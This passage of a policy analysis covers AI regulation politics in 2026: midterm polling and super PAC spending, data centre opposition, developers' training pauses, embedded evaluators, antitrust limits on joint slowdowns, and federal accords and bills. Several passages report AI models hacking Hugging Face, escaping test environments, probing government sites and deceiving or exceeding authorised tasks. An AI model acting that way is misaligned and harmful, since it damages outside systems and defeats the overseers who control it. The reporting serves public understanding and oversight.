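| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% named AI |
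| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

The exit poll doesn't contradict the others, because a voter can call six issues major but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that even more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, the warehouses of computers that developers use to train and run their models. According to Reason, people's main worry about data centres is that they will raise electricity prices. Some of the 56% were probably thinking about their bills and had no view on whether a company could control its next model.

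A small group of committed voters can still decide a close race. Suppose that 3% of voters choose a candidate based on AI alone and would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates. If four-fifths of them back the same candidate, they add 1.8 percentage points to that candidate's margin. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political groups that favour AI safety rules, made a similar point when he described politics as "stitching together intense voters". His strategy depends on those voters mostly agreeing. Voters worried about extinction may want quite different laws from voters worried about a proposed building near their homes.

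### The November midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Both sides of the argument over AI regulation had spent heavily through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One tracker, Gage, counted $27.9 million from pro-industry groups and $44.4 million from groups that wanted safety rules or opposed AI companies' political power. Another put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

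Leading the Future, the main industry network, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state rules. Its largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Carson's network, Public First, wanted binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Some of the best-funded pressure for regulation therefore came from a developer, which gave people who already suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that suit it another reason for suspicion.

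The two networks fought hardest in June, over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future gained little on policy from Bores's defeat. He lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). An AI safety campaigner told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him.

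In November, it lost all three competitive races it entered. It spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The results for Public First suggest that party mattered more than AI money or messaging. Public First backed all four Democratic winners Gage lists, but four of the five Republicans it backed lost.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together set out to punish candidates close to the AI industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Guardrails Alliance raised some of its money from employees of AI companies, for whom donating was another way to press for rules without leaving their jobs. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that year's swing to the Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats, because most of the targets were Republicans.

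Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day, 13 had records that Newsweek rated favourable to rapid AI adoption. That figure means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. Newsweek's ratings show that Republicans in Congress are much more supportive of data centres than Democrats, so any election that went badly for the party would have defeated many of the industry's supporters.

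Campaign advertising gives mixed evidence of pressure from voters. Democrats spent more on advertisements about technology and AI than on those about crime, according to Hashim and colleagues, and one advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Yet Reason reported that Democrats who stressed data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not discuss AI. Many voters who saw them would not have known that AI policy was at stake.

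The election may have mattered most by making lawmakers less afraid of the industry's spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of their spending, and that this fear is now weaker. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future, because legislators who watched its candidates lose in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina have less reason to avoid voting for regulation. But the network still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

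### Campaigns and data centres

Campaigners have mostly asked governments to act, because they accept the companies' claim that nobody can stop alone. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 said that nobody should build AI smarter than humans until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public agreed to go ahead. In March 2026, a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced shared principles on AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). The text of their declaration, in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the superintelligence statement's demand and adds a ban on systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. Developers' safety frameworks, however, allow work towards such systems if the company takes certain precautions.

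The Team Human campaign followed in the autumn, led by online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, though that total counts many people more than once because they subscribe to several channels. Supporters sign a two-sentence statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign also wants governments to track AI chips and set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

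None of these campaigns appears to have made a developer stop training a model. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies faced the same public campaigns, so OpenAI's findings about its own model better explain its pause.

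Opponents of data centres can put more direct pressure on a developer, because it needs land, electricity and usually a permit. Protests took place across the United States in July. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejecting 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly. Places that hold such votes are likely to have residents who are already angry, but in a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their own community.

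Local bans on data centres could, if enough places adopt them, slow every company that builds in the United States at once, which one company's promise to pause alone cannot do. A single ban may only send a developer to another county. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many of them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that technology shares fell sharply after the election because investors took the threat seriously.

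However, a shortage of data centres is a crude safety measure. It slows careful developers as much as reckless ones and doesn't affect data centres already running. A company with too few computers may also cut its safety research before it cuts the training of its next model.

### Incidents or admissions

No frontier developer has yet openly admitted to breaching its own safety limits, so the public reaction to such an admission is unknown. The closest comparison is between February and September. Insiders raised the alarm in both months, but dozens of members of Congress responded only in September. Between the two warnings, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped from test environments.

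The incidents probably made the later warnings easier to believe. Marks cited the break-ins, and one of Team Human's creators gave them as his reason for signing. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in had also started a broader shift in how AI laboratories thought about developing more powerful models safely. But the incidents don't fully explain the response to the September warnings, which also came closer to an election and were more explicit, with current employees putting their names to warnings of a risk of extinction.

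The incidents didn't create the opposition to data centres, which Gallup found in May, two months before the break-in. The September polls don't show how far the incidents changed people's minds about safety, because they include no earlier answers to the same questions.

A leak may do more than a formal disclosure to make a danger common knowledge. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in its share prospectus that its automated-research threshold had been met. Two weeks later, a news story described anonymous employees' fears in plain language, and four senators demanded action almost immediately.

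The premise that people will care enough to act is therefore partly right. Majorities in both parties would accept limits on AI, and politicians have noticed. But few voters follow the subject closely enough to tell a law that requires strong safeguards from one that requires a published report, and many care most about a local data centre or their electricity bill. Politicians can satisfy those voters without addressing the race between developers. In September, after the insiders' warnings, the Republican speaker of the House scheduled a vote on a bill about data centres and gave no sign of planning a vote on a broader AI bill.

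## Joint restraint among the developers

Politicians who answer voters' worries with a bill on data centres do not slow the race, but the developers could still slow it themselves. In September 2026 the heads of four developers said they wanted a slower pace. By early December two of the four had let in outside evaluators, but there was no sign that all four had agreed on a pace.

### One company slows down

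OpenAI paused training twice in three months, after its models had taken actions or reached systems that nobody had authorised.

In the first slowdown, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its August statement. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Many smaller jobs waited until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety work. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. It also made brief pauses routine. If its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

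OpenAI's September pause lasted between six and 11 days, depending on which report of its start is right. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dates the decision to a few hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the restart as 1 October, after 11 days, which would put the start around 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after that restart. If the news really was that late, rivals who relied on the press would have thought OpenAI was still holding back during those weeks.

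OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a finished model costs a developer sales but does little to slow research, since staff can start work on the next one immediately.

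A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much the two pauses slowed progress. METR has found that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles about every four months. If OpenAI had stopped all its work for 25 days, the models of a rival that carried on would have become able to complete tasks about 15% longer. The real loss was smaller because much of OpenAI's research continued. At the same rate, a six-month stop would let the rival's models complete tasks almost three times as long, which would be much harder for one company to accept.

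No rival appears to have slowed to match OpenAI. Anthropic did take steps to pause training, but it was investigating unauthorised actions by its models at the time.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time, but that today's models are much better subjects. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

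Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the group of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

By pacing he does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

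1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
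3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of verifying them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, hosting evaluators on site, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. This step doesn't oblige Anthropic to train any model more slowly. Amodei argues that it should come first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

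According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman all endorsed Dario Amodei's essay within nine hours. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI under the name SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and was the only one of the three to promise anything specific, pledging that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to evaluators.

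Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the four developers' shared public position a rare moment of agreement. It also created some common knowledge, since each developer could be sure that the other three had publicly said the same thing. But it gave none of them much evidence about what the others would do, since even a developer that meant to race would welcome its rivals' restraint.

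David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself, and especially to letting Amodei set the pace when his company was winning. This objection is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but a weaker reason to leave it to competition, which Karpf doesn't want either.

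### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step has gone furthest. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

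The assignments are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will check whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards.

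NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he thought OpenAI had picked good partners and deserved credit for running the programme without being forced to. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord from the autumn and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, but hoped he was wrong.

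Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which gives outsiders some protection and has already been useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave the team unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them doing so. If Apollo had not had that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report in the spring as mild reassurance.

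Anthropic offered evaluators access, and OpenAI promised within hours to match it and delivered a smaller version in two months. Amodei would probably count this as a partial success for his "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and the others copy it to win recruits, customers and favourable press. He says he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it.

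Amodei acknowledges that this method works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best practices are far from good enough. He adds that Anthropic has less need to be first, since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

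Some practices are also easier for companies to copy than others. Admitting evaluators does little to weaken a company's competitive position, so it can follow a rival that does this. Slowing down, however, gives a rival an immediate advantage, which a good reputation with recruits may not offset.

### Checking the pace

Neither Apollo nor Transluce is at OpenAI to check how fast the company is developing AI. An evaluator doing that would need a measure of speed and would have to be sure of seeing every large training run, including those for models kept for internal use. One possible measure is the computing power a developer uses for training each month. This is fairly easy to record, but it misses gains from better methods, which matter more as AI takes over research. Another is how quickly the models improve. Mowshowitz called it an excellent sign that OpenAI later released figures on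 how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed over time.

Evaluators must also stay with the developers for as long as the agreement lasts. If developers agree to work at half speed, one that secretly works at full speed gains a three-month lead in six months. If an evaluator finds out within two weeks, the lead is at most one week, which is hardly worth the scandal. A team that leaves after six weeks can't deter cheating this way, because a company that wanted to cheat could wait until the team left.

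Rivals needn't see what the evaluator sees, so developers could withhold from each other the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October study. For a joint slowdown, the evaluator would only have to publish whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator, which would be easier if the same one worked at every company. Amodei named METR as a suitable choice, and it is one of OpenAI's four evaluators.

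### What antitrust law allows

American law may forbid the developers to agree on a pace. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, classically agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means that companies can't defend them by giving good reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause would look much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

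The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, other developers hear about it and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
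| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Medium | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with one another | High | A court may see a plain limit on output |
| A statute requires all of them to stop | Low | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The legally safest voluntary arrangement is also the least useful. Firm commitments, notice to rivals, verification and a penalty for cheating would make a pause more likely to last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

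Developers who agree to restrain themselves might not be able to defend the agreement in court by citing the dangers of AI. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive when the risks are catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who needn't follow a lenient federal policy.

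These fears were justified within a week of Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their case relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof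 of intent.

The plaintiffs' case looks weak in one respect, because none of those statements sets a speed or a date. An agreement on either would have strengthened their case, but it would also have protected the public better. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their endorsements vague, even though vague endorsements do little to reassure rivals.

The developers have discussed a standards body. It would carry less risk if it only described good tests and safeguards, and let each company decide whether to adopt them, than if it told members when to stop. Even in the more limited role, it could indirectly help a joint slowdown by settling what "safe enough to continue" means before anyone has to apply it to a rival's model.

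A secure antitrust exemption for agreements to pace AI development would need to come from Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that they explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't stop consumers or states from suing. A narrow statute could permit agreements about dangerous capabilities and the pace of training, exclude agreements about prices, wages and customers, and require the companies to publish what they agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Cigarette makers asked for similar protection in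 1969 so that they could withdraw their broadcast advertisements together, and Congress banned the advertisements instead.

### Investors and outsiders

Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. Shareholders who bought because they expected such revenue may sell if the company slows down, and employees who own shares would lose money.

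Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it does so sometimes but not always. A joint slowdown would be much easier on investors than one company slowing down alone, because customers would have no faster competitor to move to.

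That is true only if the group includes every serious competitor. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part in a joint slowdown. Hoffman also doubts that such competitive executives could form a cartel.

A group of developers can slow down while an outsider continues at full speed, but only until the outsider catches up. If the members are six months ahead of the nearest outsider and drop to half speed, the outsider catches up after 12 months. The members have then done six months' work in 12, which gives them six extra months for safety research. If they drop to a quarter speed, the outsider catches up after eight months, when they have done two months' work, so they again gain six months. Whatever speed they choose, the extra time equals their initial lead. To get the extra year or two that Amodei wants,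 they would need to start at least a year ahead, and he says that China limits how far American companies can slow down.

This calculation assumes that the outsider's speed doesn't depend on the leaders. If the outsider makes progress partly by copying the leaders' models, it will slow down when they do, and the group will have more time.

### A conditional pledge

A developer that won't slow down alone could still promise to slow down if named rivals do. This conditional pledge is the reverse of a competitor clause, under which a developer holds back until a rival goes ahead.

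In the stag hunt, a developer had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. With a conditional pledge and perfect verification, it can sign without that confidence. If the rival also signs, both hold back and each get 4. If the rival refuses, the pledge never takes effect, and both race and each get 2, as they would have without it.

Verification won't be perfect, so a rival might sign and then race in secret, leaving the honest company with 0. Signing is then worth 4 multiplied by the chance that the rival is honest, while refusing is worth 2. The developer should sign if that chance is above one-half, which is still lower than the two-thirds needed for unconditional restraint. The difference grows in a larger group. If each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, holding back unconditionally is worthwhile with up to three rivals, while signing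 a conditional pledge is worthwhile with up to six.

A developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would willingly sign a pledge to slow down and then cheat. The pledge would restrain it only if the other developers found out quickly and were free to speed up again.

A pledge's wording can also defeat its purpose. If each company promises to stop once the others have verifiably stopped, they can all wait for one another forever without breaking the promise. The pledge should instead take effect on a fixed date after the last named company has signed.

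No developer appears to have made a complete pledge of this kind. Anthropic came closest in a June essay, which Felstead quotes, where it wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" provided that the other leading companies verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about its own behaviour, and it doesn't name the rivals, a date or an evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged in the essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its safety framework contains a conditional promise about models that could automate research, but the promise lapses if even one competitor is careless.

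By the end of November, Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He still wanted development to slow down. A rival could see this as consistent with the June essay, since slowing down differs from stopping, but it would have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop.

Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. His second essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing more generally. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following these rules voluntarily. A law could bind Meta as well as the four who spoke up in September, and nobody could sue the companies for obeying it. In June, Felstead thought legislation was the cleanest solution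 and the least likely to come soon.

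## The response in Washington

Developers had asked the US government for limits. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The same day, a single objection in the Senate stopped a bill that would have made some safety duties compulsory.

The Trump administration had relied on voluntary cooperation for months. In June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access to their models. He had postponed an earlier version, and the final one cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Officials disagreed about how far to go. According to anonymous sources cited in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, David Sacks's camp put innovation first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions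 on models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted developers to give the government a first look at new models voluntarily, and the June order largely followed their approach.

### The White House Accord

The September document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general, and on the day he signed the accord he also ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta's signature was valuable because Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in a joint slowdown. Microsoft and Amazon, which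 both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, are not on the list.

Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
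3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord contains no penalty, no government review of the results and no duty to publish an audit. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

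The four layers partly fix one weakness of the safety frameworks, that each company judges its own compliance. They also cover models in training, and unreleased models caused some of the summer's worst incidents. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Such warnings would be harder for executives to brush aside if they also went to a board committee.

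But each company still writes the standard its auditor applies. The Accord also sets no limit on pace, so a developer could fill every post on the list and train its next model as fast as its computers allow. Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The December deadlines

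The Accord had no dates. They came later from the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December, after the task force met the six companies, the White House published the dates below, which are taken from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

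| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Bring in an auditor from outside |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors for a compliance review |

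Publishing the dates makes the promises easier to check. A company without an auditor on New Year's Day would embarrass itself and the White House. But the promises remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditor's findings. Companies also have to hire the auditor a month before they need any standards for it to check. Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI probably have more to do to meet the auditing deadline than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had called most strongly for oversight and were already working with outside evaluators.

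### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to make some of these duties law. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to provide access to a model 45 days before release and to report incidents. On the day of the Accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because one objection is enough to block such a request, its failure shows little about how many senators supported the bill.

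Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would have placed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that he was frustrated and that a committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the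 new Congress.

Overriding state laws risked losing support even among people who wanted a strong federal law. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

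Other members wanted the power to switch a model off. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected to it. A similar House bill dates from 23 July, soon after news broke that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The House bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, as PYMNTS explains in *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026).

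Three further bills set out consequences for developers that don't comply. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody could deploy such a model without taking part (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). Under the Great American AI Act, licensed private bodies would audit developers, and developers would have to report any hazards the auditors found (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

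None of these bills had become law by early December. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

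The demands grew sharper after 24 November, when Axios reported that employees feared their companies' unreleased models. Madison Mills collected senators' reactions. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies "now". Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until the following year. Bernie Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI development. Kelly's examiners would make a race easier to detect, while the pause Sanders wanted, if the government enforced it, would stop the race among American developers without requiring them to trust each other.

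### The case against the bills

Opponents have several objections, and each applies more to some bills than to others. One is that an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so any delay it causes could help them catch up. Warner argued on television that the United States could strengthen safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). He has a good case for his own bill, because the 45 days would fall between finishing a model and selling it, and staff could keep training the next one during that time. Chinese companies might gain a few weeks in the market but no research time. The objection is much stronger against Sanders's pause, because a foreign rival would gain a month of research for every month it lasted.

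Another reason is that regulation can slow innovation. Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The industry group NetChoice supports much of the Great American AI Act but told ArcaMax that its audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a bill that would require developers to make their models' weights available for testing by the National Security Agency. Each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, which threatens safety as well as profit. A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations at least spares small companies the paperwork.

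Some opponents also distrust the companies that are asking for rules. If Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation to keep out competitors, then a voluntary accord is safer than a law, since nobody can use it to shut down a smaller rival. But the Accord gives the same companies even more say over the rules, which weakens this argument. Licensed auditors and government-set standards would address the suspicion more directly.

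The government could also abuse a kill switch, for example by threatening to shut down a safe model because its owner had annoyed the president. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that danger by setting time limits on emergency orders. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, though the commerce secretary could renew it.

### What a developer would lose by racing

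In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, only an expected penalty above one point makes a developer hold back.

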